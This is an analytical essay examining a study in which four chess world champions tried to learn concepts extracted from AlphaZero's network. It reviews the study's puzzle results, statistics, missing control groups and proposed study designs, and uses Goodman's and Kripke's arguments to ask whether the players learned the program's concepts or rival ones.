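Schut and colleagues recruited four of the top 0.004 percent of internationally ranked players, and describe them all as former or current world champions. They do not say which player achieved which score. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the free chess site Lichess, names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

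In Phase 1, each grandmaster tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles. In Phase 2, they studied the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero's search had produced. In Phase 3, they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to Phase 1 or Phase 3. According to the preprint, the grandmasters worked at home and had two hours for Phase 1, one for Phase 2 and two for Phase 3.

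The grandmasters received no name or description for any concept and no indication of which puzzles belonged together. To learn a concept, they had to work out for themselves what several of AlphaZero's plans had in common. Schut and colleagues compare this with ordinary chess training, where students solve a set of puzzles on one theme. Those students usually know the theme, however. The researchers left out written explanations because they did not want a misleading description to interfere with learning.

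Three of the grandmasters worked on three concepts each, and the fourth worked on four. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. No two grandmasters received the same set of concepts. The researchers could not predict which concepts people could learn, so they preferred to try many of them once. A difference between two grandmasters' results could therefore be due to the players or to the concepts.

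A move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so a strong alternative would count as a mistake. According to the preprint, the grandmasters also wrote down their reasoning, and Schut and colleagues marked a matching move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong. This guards against lucky guesses and moves found for unrelated reasons. It also makes the score depend partly on the researchers' judgement, because they have to decide whether a grandmaster's comments match an idea that has no agreed description.

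### The results

All four grandmasters solved more puzzles after they had studied AlphaZero's lines.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero on 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) in Phase 1 and 24 of 51 (47 percent) in Phase 3. The first grandmaster accounted for five of the eleven additional correct answers, while the fourth solved only one more puzzle than in Phase 1.

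The results by concept are more mixed. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3, and did worse on 2. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one harder puzzle could make an improvement look like no change. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, and they conclude that people could learn most of the concepts.

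In Phase 1, world champions disagreed with AlphaZero about three quarters of the time, so the puzzles did not just repeat standard themes. But the puzzles came from positions where even a slightly weaker AlphaZero would have chosen another move, so players could have failed them because they lacked a concept or because the positions were very difficult to calculate.

### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

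One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a particular concept in Phase 1 and two of four in Phase 3. Schut and colleagues describe two of the Phase 1 puzzles in detail, but these were part of the lesson, not the puzzles the grandmaster later solved.

In the first, it is White's ninth move. The grandmaster played 9.Be3, which brings a bishop towards the centre and follows the usual opening advice to bring pieces into play and control the middle of the board. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, which puts the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal. In AlphaZero's line, Black then attacks the bishop by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

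Each side has made exactly one extra move, so White has lost no time. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. Tempting an opponent to advance a pawn near the king is a familiar idea, since pawns cannot move backwards and the advance may leave a permanent weakness. AlphaZero's use of that weakness is less familiar.

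Black castles, moving the king behind its pawns. The players then exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black moves a knight to g4, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. Almost any player would save the queen, but AlphaZero takes the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then recaptures the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, plus the pawn it took earlier.

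Queen sacrifices usually lead to checkmate or win material back within a few moves. In this one, White continues to bring its pieces into play. Schut and colleagues say that White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and that White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. Lichess's evaluation also favours White or Black depending on the position of this one pawn. This is probably because the White pawn on g4, which captured the knight, can advance to g5 and attack the pawn on h6, which would help open lines towards the king.

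The second puzzle for the same concept also starts with a quiet move, queen to d2. Five moves later, White sacrifices a pawn by advancing it from in front of its king, which gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. After studying AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but said the pawn advance was "not natural".

In both puzzles, AlphaZero makes a modest move that improves its position and prepares a much later sacrifice, against the normal rules about material or king safety. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept is to use an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes. They admit that it is unclear what makes these two plans a single distinct concept for AlphaZero.

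The researchers built a graph linking the new concept vectors to familiar ones, with stronger links between concepts that are more closely related or occur together more often. The new concept had positive links to space, the area where a player's pieces can move freely, and to recapturing material. Both links fit the puzzles, but they would also fit many other chess plans.

Lichess doubts how much of the concept the grandmasters learned. Its article argues that people often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject the move because they miss a critical reply several moves later. In the first puzzle, a grandmaster could easily notice that 9.Bg5 would provoke the pawn to move to h6. It is harder to see that a queen sacrifice four moves later works with the pawn on h6 and loses with it on h7. On this view, the grandmaster's mistake was mainly in calculation. A Phase 2 lesson might still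 help, since someone who has seen quiet queen sacrifices succeed may be more willing to calculate them. They would then have learned which lines deserve attention, but that knowledge may be much broader than the concept the vector represents.

### A concept that did not transfer

The 2023 preprint also describes a less successful case. The concept seemed to involve gaining a space advantage, usually by advancing pawns so that the opponent's pieces have fewer good squares. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, 33.g4, in a Phase 1 puzzle before any teaching, but missed its move 18.a4 in a Phase 3 puzzle after studying AlphaZero's lines for this concept.

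Both moves advance a pawn near the edge of the board. A pawn on g4 controls f5 and h5, so Black's pieces cannot safely settle on those squares. A pawn on a4 likewise controls b5 on the other side of the board. Every grandmaster knows that pawns can gain space like this. But in any position, many pawn moves gain some space, and most of them have drawbacks. An advanced pawn may become hard to defend, and the time might have been better used elsewhere. The difficulty is recognising when the space outweighs these drawbacks.

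The failure is hard to interpret because one correct answer followed by one wrong answer fits several explanations. The grandmaster may have found 33.g4 through ordinary knowledge of pawn play, in which case the correct answer in Phase 1 didn't depend on AlphaZero's concept. The second puzzle may have been harder. Or the vector may have grouped positions that have little in common to a human, so the grandmaster had nothing to carry over from the first set to the second.

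The description of the more successful concept also includes "space", through its link in the graph. Evidently, two of AlphaZero's concepts can share a human label and still differ in how well people learn them. Such a label roughly identifies the kind of chess involved, and probably could not have replaced the prototypes for teaching the concept.

### What the researchers claim

In their abstract, Schut and colleagues call the work a "preliminary human study" and describe the result as "a proof of concept" for using a highly capable program's knowledge to extend what people know. All four grandmasters improved, which they take to suggest that the concepts lie at the frontier of human understanding. In the main text, they say that a larger study would be needed to draw statistical conclusions. They also mention other factors that may have affected the scores, including uneven puzzle difficulty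 and the possibility that Phase 2 primed the players to look for unusual moves in general.

The study gives good evidence that four exceptional players matched AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its plans. Schut and colleagues go further and present the higher scores as a sign that the players learned and applied AlphaZero's concepts. This stronger claim also requires that the players acquired the concepts the vectors represent, and that those concepts were new to them.

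The researchers offer a conjecture about how AlphaZero's chess differs from human chess. On their account, people learn early which ideas belong to which kinds of position, and may not consider an idea where it does not usually apply. AlphaZero worked out its own associations from self-play. It gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If this is right, much of AlphaZero's superhuman knowledge may consist of familiar ideas applied in positions where people would not usually consider them. The grandmasters' comments fit this explanation, since they called some moves "something new" but could usually say what the moves were for.

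Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles from the human experiment, but not AlphaZero's code and games, which are proprietary, or the grandmasters' individual answers, which they withheld for privacy. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, therefore extended the comparison of chosen and rejected lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. He found features that seemed to correspond to ideas such as protecting a piece or threatening with a rook. But when a simple classifier using all his features labeled a position as coming from a chosen line, it was right only 58 percent of the time. This suggests that the contrast between good and bad lines can be faint, but it is not a failed replication, because his network and method were different.

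More recently, in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) scored written explanations of chess moves by how well their ideas separated good positions from bad ones in continuations the explainer had not seen. They state that this does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

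## Whether the explanation caused the improvement

All four grandmasters matched AlphaZero more often after studying its lines. This supports the explanations only if the improvement was more than luck and the lesson on these particular concepts caused it. The published scores allow a rough check for luck. Checking the cause would require a control group of players who had the same kind of lesson without the concepts, and the study had none.

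### How much of the rise could be luck

Schut and colleagues report 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 51 after it. The calculations below are this report's own and use only the published counts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so we can calculate how often chance alone would produce such a gap. Suppose the lesson had no effect, and each grandmaster would have solved the same puzzles in either phase. The four players solved 37 puzzles in total. Random assignment would put about 18 of those in Phase 3 on average, but the actual number was 24. An imbalance that large, in either direction, would occur about 3 percent of the time. It is therefore unlikely that Phase 3 happened to contain the easier puzzles.

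That calculation concerns these four people, who are a small sample for judging whether other players would improve. If each player were equally likely to go up or down, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight. Much of the rise also came from the player who started at zero, a score that cannot fall. The other three went from 13 of 40 (33 percent) to 19 of 39 (49 percent). If nothing had really changed, a difference of that size would arise about 14 percent of the time.

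By concept, scores rose on eight, fell on two and stayed level on three. A sign test leaves out the ties and assumes that a rise and a fall are equally likely. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to two is then

$$2 \times \frac{45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.11,$$

which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is crude, since it treats a gain of one puzzle the same as a gain of three, and it can easily miss a real effect.

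Schut and colleagues used the size of the changes instead. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. A standard error estimates how far an average would typically move if researchers repeated the study, here with other concepts. A gain seven times its standard error would be overwhelming evidence, but the figure of 0.12 is hard to reconcile with the counts. For changes $d_1, \dots, d_n$ with average $\bar{d}$, the usual formula is

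$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}{n - 1}}.$$

The standard error is at least about 0.32. It is smallest when the 13 changes are as similar as the published counts allow, with five concepts going up by two puzzles, three going up by one, three staying level and two going down by one, for a total gain of 11. The researchers do not explain in the main text how they arrived at 0.12, so they may have used a different definition of standard error.

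With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still be significant (p ≈ 0.02), but this is the most favourable case. The published scores are equally consistent with three concepts going up by three puzzles, five going up by one, and one of the two that fell going down by two, which would give p ≈ 0.07. Both p-values treat the concepts as independent, but each grandmaster worked on three or four of them, and a player having a good day would probably do well on several.

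The table of results also has a small inconsistency. It lists the fourth grandmaster's scores as 6 of 16 and 7 of 15, and the improvement as 6 percent. Those scores amount to a rise of about 9 percentage points, whereas a second score of 7 of 16 would make the rise about 6. The preprint gives this player's scores as 38 and 44 percent, which also fits 7 of 16. The correction would lower the total only slightly, from 47 percent to 46 percent (24 of 52).

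The grandmasters probably got better at matching AlphaZero on these puzzles, but the evidence is modest, and much weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would suggest.

### Practice and the answer key

Random assignment of the puzzles guards against the second test being easier. But the players all took the phases in the same order, so anything that happened to them between the two tests could have raised or lowered their scores.

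By Phase 3, each grandmaster had spent up to two hours on 12 or 16 of these positions. Players at this level have little left to learn about solving puzzles in general, but these puzzles were unusual, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to them. Fatigue, on the other hand, would lower scores. Schut and colleagues also mention that overthinking may have affected the scores. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether practice and fatigue cancelled out or one outweighed the other.

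The grandmasters could also have learned how the answer key worked, because it consisted of AlphaZero's moves and they saw 12 or 16 of these in Phase 2. According to the preprint, Schut and colleagues did not remove puzzles in which another move was nearly as good, and a grandmaster disputed some of the moves in the answer key. Such puzzles may have been fairly common, because the positions came from disagreements between two strong versions of AlphaZero, and strong players often disagree because both moves are good. Leaving out pairs of lines with similar values only ensures that AlphaZero's line is clearly better than one particular alternative, and a third move could still be about as good.

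Suppose a player faces 12 such puzzles and, in six of them, correctly narrows the choice to two equally good moves. Guessing between the two will get three of the six right on average. The lesson then shows that AlphaZero tends to provoke a pawn advance before it retreats a piece, or to keep its queen flexible, and the player now picks AlphaZero's move in five of the six. The score has gone up by two puzzles without any improvement in the player's chess. The average gain in the study was only 2.75 puzzles per grandmaster. The researchers' rule that the reasoning must also be right would not prevent this, because the player has sound reasons for either move.

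A player who can guess which moves AlphaZero prefers has learned something true about the program. But the player could have learned this from any collection of its moves, even one chosen without using a concept vector.

### Priming

Schut and colleagues concede that the lesson may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, and say it is unclear how much this influenced the results. But they say that grandmasters "routinely search for nonobvious ideas when analyzing chess positions", and so are arguably harder to prime than weaker players.

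This reply is reasonable up to a point. A world champion already knows, without learning it from AlphaZero, that a sacrifice might work. The players also knew in Phase 1 that they were solving puzzles, which hints that the obvious move may be wrong. If general alertness were enough, they should have solved more than a quarter of the puzzles at the start.

But they may have been alert to the wrong kind of surprise. Many chess puzzles have a forcing solution that starts with a check or a capture, whereas several of AlphaZero's solutions start with a quiet move whose purpose becomes clear much later. One grandmaster called such an idea "hard to spot" even after seeing the answer. After studying a dozen of these lines, a player will probably spend more time on quiet moves, even without noticing what the puzzles for any one concept have in common. The reply also only compares top players with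 weaker ones, so it does not show that priming has no effect on top players. The improvement was roughly one additional correct answer for every five puzzles, which a slight change in where the players looked for moves could explain.

Priming is also hard to separate from learning if, as the researchers conjecture, AlphaZero differs from people partly by applying familiar ideas in positions where people would not consider them. A player who became more willing to consider those ideas would have learned something valuable from AlphaZero. But almost any selection of AlphaZero's games might encourage that willingness, so it would be very weak evidence that the concept vectors helped.

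Researchers could test for priming by mixing in puzzles where AlphaZero plays the natural move. If players had only learned to distrust natural moves, they would do worse on these puzzles after the lesson, whereas learning when a particular idea applies should not hurt their performance.

### The comparison that only the machine students had

Practice, familiarity with the answer key and priming would all affect a control group of players who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The group's results would show the combined effect of these influences, without separate estimates of each. The experiments with machine students included such a control group. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also compared the concept prototypes with prototypes of a random vector. In the published version, they state that showing a machine student the prototypes of a random vector would lead to no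 improvement.

That control arm was included because almost any lesson from a much stronger teacher might help. The same concern applies to the grandmasters, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, there was little room for a control arm.

The machine students might seem to fill the gap, since they did learn more from concept prototypes than from random positions. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, set out a condition under which this kind of substitution works. They were interested in using language models in place of human participants to compare explanations, but their argument also applies to a chess program. Let $\mu_H(i)$ be the average human score after lesson $i$, and let the machine's average be $\mu_M(i) = \mu_H(i) + \epsilon(i)$, where $\epsilon(i)$ is the machine's error as an estimate of people. The machine is certain to rank lessons $i$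 and $j$ in the same order as people do if

$$|\epsilon(i) - \epsilon(j)| < |\mu_H(i) - \mu_H(j)|.$$

If a machine's scores differ from people's by the same amount after both lessons, they still rank the lessons correctly. For example, suppose people would score 46 percent after studying concept prototypes and 44 percent after studying random positions. A machine that scores 20 points lower after both lessons gets 26 and 24 percent, which keeps the order. If it scores 20 points lower after the concept prototypes but only 15 points lower after the random positions, it gets 26 and 29 percent, which reverses the order. If people would learn equally well from both lessons, even a tiny difference between the machine's errors would wrongly rank one above the other.

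In this case, the errors could easily differ. A machine student had 50 passes through its prototypes and learned from AlphaZero's move probabilities, while a grandmaster had five minutes or less for each puzzle and already had a lifetime of chess experience. A person reading a few lines of play would miss many of the patterns that a network can extract from small differences in probability. But a grandmaster may learn a great deal from one striking example that would barely change a network. The machine students' results show that a program can learn something more easily from the prototypes than from random positions, but not that the grandmasters learned the same thing or would have learned less from random positions.

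### What people learn from strong play alone

People have improved by studying superhuman programs without being taught any concepts extracted from them. The best evidence comes from Go, where a free program based on the same kind of deep learning became available in early 2017.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review, summarises research by Choi and colleagues on the quality of individual decisions in Go games. Decision quality had been fairly stable until the release of a Go program. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off in less than two years at about two percentage points above where it started. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period, using a superhuman program to study more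 than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Shin and colleagues find that such programs "may have improved" human decisions. The improvement coincided with an increase in moves that nobody had made before.

A rise after 2017 could have causes other than the programs, such as better online opponents or a stronger generation of young players. The same review describes an earlier study by Shin and colleagues that comes closer to having a control group. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the open-source program and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The comparison is useful because it covers the same years for both groups, but players were not randomly assigned to the army. Military service could have held back their Go in other ways, such as by leaving them less time to play. One group's improvement can also be significant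 and the other's not, even when the difference between the groups is small.

In Go, AI programs are far stronger than the humans who learn from them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 and reports that no human has passed 3,900. By the standard formula, a player rated 1,285 points below an opponent should win about one game in 1,600. Human players should be able to learn something from nearly every game played by a program that far ahead of them. The study also reports that both amateurs and professionals have noticeably improved with the help of these programs.

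Players may have improved partly by copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes how researchers replayed 300 years of human games and checked how often a program similar to AlphaGo Zero would have chosen the same move. Agreement has increased steeply since 2017, and one hypothesis is that people copy the program's solutions and pass them on. Someone who has memorised a program's reply to a common opening will agree with the program more often, even without understanding the reason for the move.

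The grandmasters could not have succeeded in that way, because the Phase 3 puzzles were new to them. The Go players also had months or years with a program they could question about any position, while the grandmasters had an hour with fixed lines of play. The evidence from Go therefore shows that strong players can learn from a superhuman program when nobody has searched its network for concepts, but it does not show that mere exposure produced the grandmasters' gain. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* mentions the progress in Go alongside the chess study, and says that the grandmasters applied strategic concepts extracted from an AI system after seeing a few examples. This description attributes the gain to the extracted concepts, but the gain may have come from seeing AlphaZero's examples.

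Studies with a control group show how much that distinction can matter. Kenny and colleagues argue that a score for an explanation is meaningful only when compared with alternatives, which should include giving no explanation. In one of their examples, Warren and colleagues taught non-experts to make predictions about blood alcohol. The correct answers came from the Widmark equation, a standard formula whose inputs include a person's weight and how much they have drunk. During training, one group received causal explanations, which describe the factors that led to a result. Another received counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different result, such as having one drink fewer. A control group received neither. Everyone then made predictions for new cases.

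The counterfactual group got 63.6 percent right, the causal group 61.4 percent, and the control group 59.0 percent. The explanations can therefore account for at most 4.6 percentage points of the counterfactual group's score and 2.4 points of the causal group's. Even these small differences may be partly due to luck, since averages alone do not show how much the groups would vary by chance.

### A study with the missing control arms

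A study of chess players could separate the effect of a concept from the effect of AlphaZero's play in general. It would randomly assign players to three groups, and each group would study the same number of positions, with AlphaZero's lines, for the same amount of time. All players would then solve the same new puzzles, each a prototype of the concept being tested.

| Arm | Positions in the lesson | Possible sources of a gain |
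|---|---|---|
| Random positions | Random positions from AlphaZero's games | Practice, the answer key, priming and general lessons from strong play |
| Random vector | Prototypes of a random vector | The same, plus any benefit of the selection method |
| Concept | Prototypes of the concept vector | The same, plus the concept |

The random-vector arm is necessary because the method for selecting prototypes may favour instructive positions whatever the vector represents. The machine students' results on random positions gave some reason to suspect this. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers could shuffle the concept vector's numbers among the network's activations. The shuffled vector would have the same length and the same number of zeros, but would no longer point in the direction they found.

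Suppose, using invented numbers, that players solved 25 percent of the puzzles before any lesson. Afterwards, the group that studied random positions solved 35 percent, the group that studied the random vector's prototypes solved 38 percent, and the group that studied the concept's prototypes solved 46 percent. Of the concept group's 21-point gain, 10 points would be due to what any lesson from AlphaZero provides and 3 to the way the researchers selected positions. Only the remaining 8 points would support the claim that the concept vector captured something worth teaching. If all three groups reached 46 percent, the lessons would still have helped, but the search for concepts would have added nothing.

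A study like this would have to be much larger than the original. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5 percent level, each arm needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

answers. If the control arms stayed at 25 percent while the concept arm reached 46, about 80 answers per arm would be enough. If general influences were responsible for half of the gain, the researchers would have to tell 46 percent from 35 percent, which takes about 310. With 12 puzzles per player, that means 26 players in each arm and 78 in total. If the concept added only 4.6 points, as the better explanation did in the blood alcohol experiment, each arm would need roughly 1,800 answers. The four grandmasters gave 51 answers after their lesson.

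These figures assume that every answer is independent, but stronger players tend to get more puzzles right, so 12 answers from one player provide less information than one answer each from 12 players. If the correlation between answers from the same player were 0.1, the required number of answers would rise by a factor of $1 + 11 \times 0.1 = 2.1$. The study would then need about 650 answers per arm, from around 54 players.

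There are too few world champions for a large enough study. Schut and colleagues chose elite players because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts, and they say that other players might need to be taught differently. A study of ordinary grandmasters or strong club players could be large enough, but if those players failed to learn a concept, a world champion might still be able to learn it.

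With very few players, it might be better to teach each player some concepts and test them on both those and others. For example, each grandmaster could study prototypes of two concepts, chosen at random for each player from a set of four, and then solve new puzzles for all four. Practice, priming and knowledge of the answer key should help with all four. Only learning specific to the taught concepts should raise scores on those two more than on the others. Each player would serve as their own control, so differences in strength between players would largely cancel out. The researchers would still need many answers, and if two concepts are related, a lesson on one might help with the other, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

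In either design, the people who judge the players' written reasoning should not know which lesson each player had. They should also score each move separately on whether it matches AlphaZero's and on how much it worsens the position according to a strong chess program. If the players only learned to guess AlphaZero's preference between equally good moves, they will match AlphaZero more often, but their moves will be no better.

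## Whether people learned the program's concept or a different one

If players in a larger study with control arms gained more from a concept's prototypes than from any other lesson, the prototypes would have caused the extra gain. But the players might still have learned a different concept from the one the vector represents. In the original study, a grandmaster saw four worked examples of each concept and then tried four new puzzles, and more than one idea will fit those eight positions.

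### Many concepts fit the same examples

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a famous version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman invented a rival property, "grue", which is defined using some future time $t$. A thing that someone examines before $t$ is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two generalisations disagree only about emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

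Whether green or grue looks simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Grue looks artificial to us because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered this objection by defining a partner for grue, "bleen", which covers things examined before $t$ that are blue and other things that are green. People who had grown up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", so green would look artificial to them for the same reason.

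Saul Kripke applied a similar argument to rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. A "bizarre" sceptic asks this person why 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5. All the person's earlier sums fit addition, but they fit quus, a function that gives 5 here, equally well. Saying "I am carrying on as before" does not help, since a person who had meant quus all along could say the same. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as saying that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function.

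Goodman's problem is about which generalisation a learner should believe given the evidence, while Kripke's is about what fact about a person makes it true that they meant addition by "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes Kripke's argument as a sceptical attack on a certain conception of meaning and understanding, and notes that he offered it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Goodman's problem is enough to cause trouble for the chess study, but Kripke's adds a difficulty when AlphaZero plays a bad move. Running the program shows which move it plays, but not whether the bad move follows from its concept or is a mistake in applying it.

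### Why people usually learn what their teacher meant

Children learn what "green" means from a few examples, and none of them learn "grue" instead. Goodman thought this was because "green" is better entrenched, meaning people have used it in many more past predictions. Other philosophers say we favour simpler concepts, or concepts that match real divisions in nature.

A different reply is that people tend to generalise in similar ways. When someone points at a thing, other people look where the finger points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* entry contrasts this with cats, which react to pointing in seemingly random ways, and reports Wittgenstein's view that language and concept formation depend on the possibility of such agreement. A teacher therefore doesn't have to rule out every rival concept, because the pupil will never consider most of them.

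Shared tendencies explain why people reach the same answer, but they don't make that answer correct. Wright (1984), discussing Kripke's book, accepts as a useful framework the idea that a community is no better able than a lone speaker to secure objective meaning. This hardly matters in ordinary teaching, because the teacher's own concept came from the same tendencies, so the pupil's most natural guess is usually the one the teacher intended.

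### When the teacher is a program

AlphaZero does not have human tendencies, although its network design and training must favour some patterns over others. Part of the reply still applies, because people and AlphaZero play the same game, and a concept that loses games will not last long with either. This is presumably why McGrath and colleagues found so many familiar concepts in the network. If a vector represented something like material advantage, a grandmaster could probably identify it from a handful of examples.

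However, the study was designed to exclude concepts like that. The novelty filter kept vectors that could be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, so shared tendencies are least likely to help with the concepts the grandmasters were shown. Goodman's own reply, which favors the better entrenched idea, is even less useful here. People have never used a superhuman concept, so it has no entrenchment, and a learner who followed Goodman's rule would always choose a familiar rival.

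Favouring simplicity doesn't guarantee a match either, because a grandmaster and the search for concept vectors may both pick the simplest concept that fits but judge simplicity differently. The search measured it by the L1 norm, which depends on the axes used to describe the network's activations. In a layer with two activations, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has an L1 norm of 1.4. If we rotate the axes so that one of them lies along this direction, it becomes (1, 0) and its norm falls to 1, though the concept is the same. A grandmaster's sense of what is simple comes from chess books, coaches and thousands of games.

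Schut and colleagues describe several differences between AlphaZero and human players that could mislead a human learner. AlphaZero's training never penalised it for taking a long time to win, so it sometimes chooses a slow win where a person would simplify the position and finish the game. A grandmaster who sees AlphaZero spend ten moves regrouping its pieces will look for a strategic reason. There may be one, but in some positions AlphaZero may have rated a fast win and a slow one equally, and the player will then have learned a principle that the program doesn't follow.

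### When two concepts count as the same

To decide whether people learned AlphaZero's concept, we need a standard for when two concepts are the same. At least three are possible.

The weakest standard for counting two concepts as the same is that they give the same answers on the test. If $c(x)$ is the answer that follows from the program's concept on problem $x$, and $r(x)$ is the answer that follows from a rival concept, the standard requires $c(x) = r(x)$ for every $x$ in the test. By this standard, addition and quus are the same if the test only includes sums with small numbers.

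A stronger standard is that $c(x) = r(x)$ for every possible problem, whether or not anyone ever sets it. This distinguishes addition from quus.

The strongest standard also requires the person and the program to have the same grounds for their answers. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa. If one student picked out these triangles by measuring sides and another by measuring angles, they would never disagree, but most people would say they were using different concepts.

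For players who only want to improve, a concept is good enough if it gives the right answers in positions they are likely to meet. To show that people learned the concept the explanation picks out, researchers need at least to show that people's answers also agree with that concept in positions outside the test. They can't expect perfect agreement, since the grandmasters matched AlphaZero on fewer than half of the puzzles even after the lesson. It is more reasonable to require that the grandmasters' right and wrong answers fit AlphaZero's concept better than they fit any plausible rival. Finding out what AlphaZero itself relies on requires tests inside the network.

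When Schut and colleagues built their graph of concepts, they started with 1,371 vectors, including ones for familiar human concepts, and dropped 580 because their scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those of another vector. Some of these are probably harmless duplicates, such as separate middlegame and endgame versions of the same human concept. But a correlation measured on a few thousand positions is close to the weakest standard for treating two vectors as the same, since it compares them only on a sample. Two vectors that agree almost perfectly there could still score some unusual type of position differently.

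The grandmasters' answers also show that a player can match AlphaZero's move without seeing its whole plan. In one Phase 3 puzzle, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's knight move, 10.Ndf4. Two moves later, one of AlphaZero's lines continues with 12.Ng1, returning the other knight to its starting square. The grandmaster had not thought of that idea but liked it once they saw it. The researchers scored the first move and checked the player's comments for wrong reasoning, but the concept is supposed to motivate a whole plan. Asking players what they would do at later points in the line would be an easy way to compare more of that plan.

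### How often a test misses the difference

Suppose a rival concept gives a different answer from the program's concept on a share $d$ of problems. If researchers choose $n$ test problems at random, the chance that none of them separates the two concepts is

$$(1 - d)^n.$$

With $d = 0.1$ and 12 problems, the probability that a test cannot distinguish the program's concept from the rival, however well people answer, is $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$.

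The grandmasters who were given 12 puzzles in Phase 3 were working on three concepts, so each concept had only four puzzles. The chance that none of the four is a separating problem is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

| Problems on which the rival differs | No separating problem in 4 | In 12 | In 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 78% | 55% |
| 10% | 66% | 28% | 4% |
| 30% | 24% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

There may also be many rival concepts. If 20 concepts each disagree with AlphaZero's on 10 percent of problems, about six of them, on average, will agree with it on all 12 problems of a test. With 30 problems, the average falls below one.

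A test that includes a separating problem may still give only weak evidence of which concept a player learned, because players make mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a player who has AlphaZero's concept finds its move on 70 percent of separating problems, and a player who has the rival concept finds that move on 20 percent. One matching answer then raises the odds in favour of AlphaZero's concept by a factor of $0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5$, and three raise them by a factor of about 43. If the two players are equally strong, a correct answer on a problem where both concepts lead to the same move leaves the odds unchanged, so a perfect score on a long test made up of such problems provides no evidence about which concept the player has.

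### Choosing problems that separate two concepts

Researchers can tell much better which concept people learned if they choose the test problems deliberately. They first need to write down the rival concepts people might have learned instead, precisely enough to get an answer from each on any position. A rival could be a rule such as "prefer a move that is neither a capture nor a check", or another concept vector, which researchers can use to score any two lines of play and choose between them. They then apply the program's concept and the rivals to a large collection of positions and keep those where the answers differ.

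If $d = 0.1$, a search through 1,000 positions should find about 100 separating problems. The researchers would still have to discard those that are much too hard or have two moves that are about equally good. They would learn more about this rival from a dozen of the rest than from a dozen random prototypes, of which only one or two would separate it from the program's concept. Each problem could also separate several rivals at once. In the ideal case, where every problem divides the remaining rivals evenly and people answer reliably, ten problems could reduce about 1,000 rivals to one. Ai and colleagues tried to teach this same strategy with faulty circuits.

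Near-miss counterexamples are especially useful: pairs of problems that look almost identical but have different answers under the concept being tested. In the puzzle with 9.Bg5, for example, the queen sacrifice works with Black's pawn on h6 but loses with the pawn on h7. A player who had learned "AlphaZero gives up its queen for active pieces" would sacrifice in both positions, while one who had learned to exploit the weakness on h6 would sacrifice only in the first.

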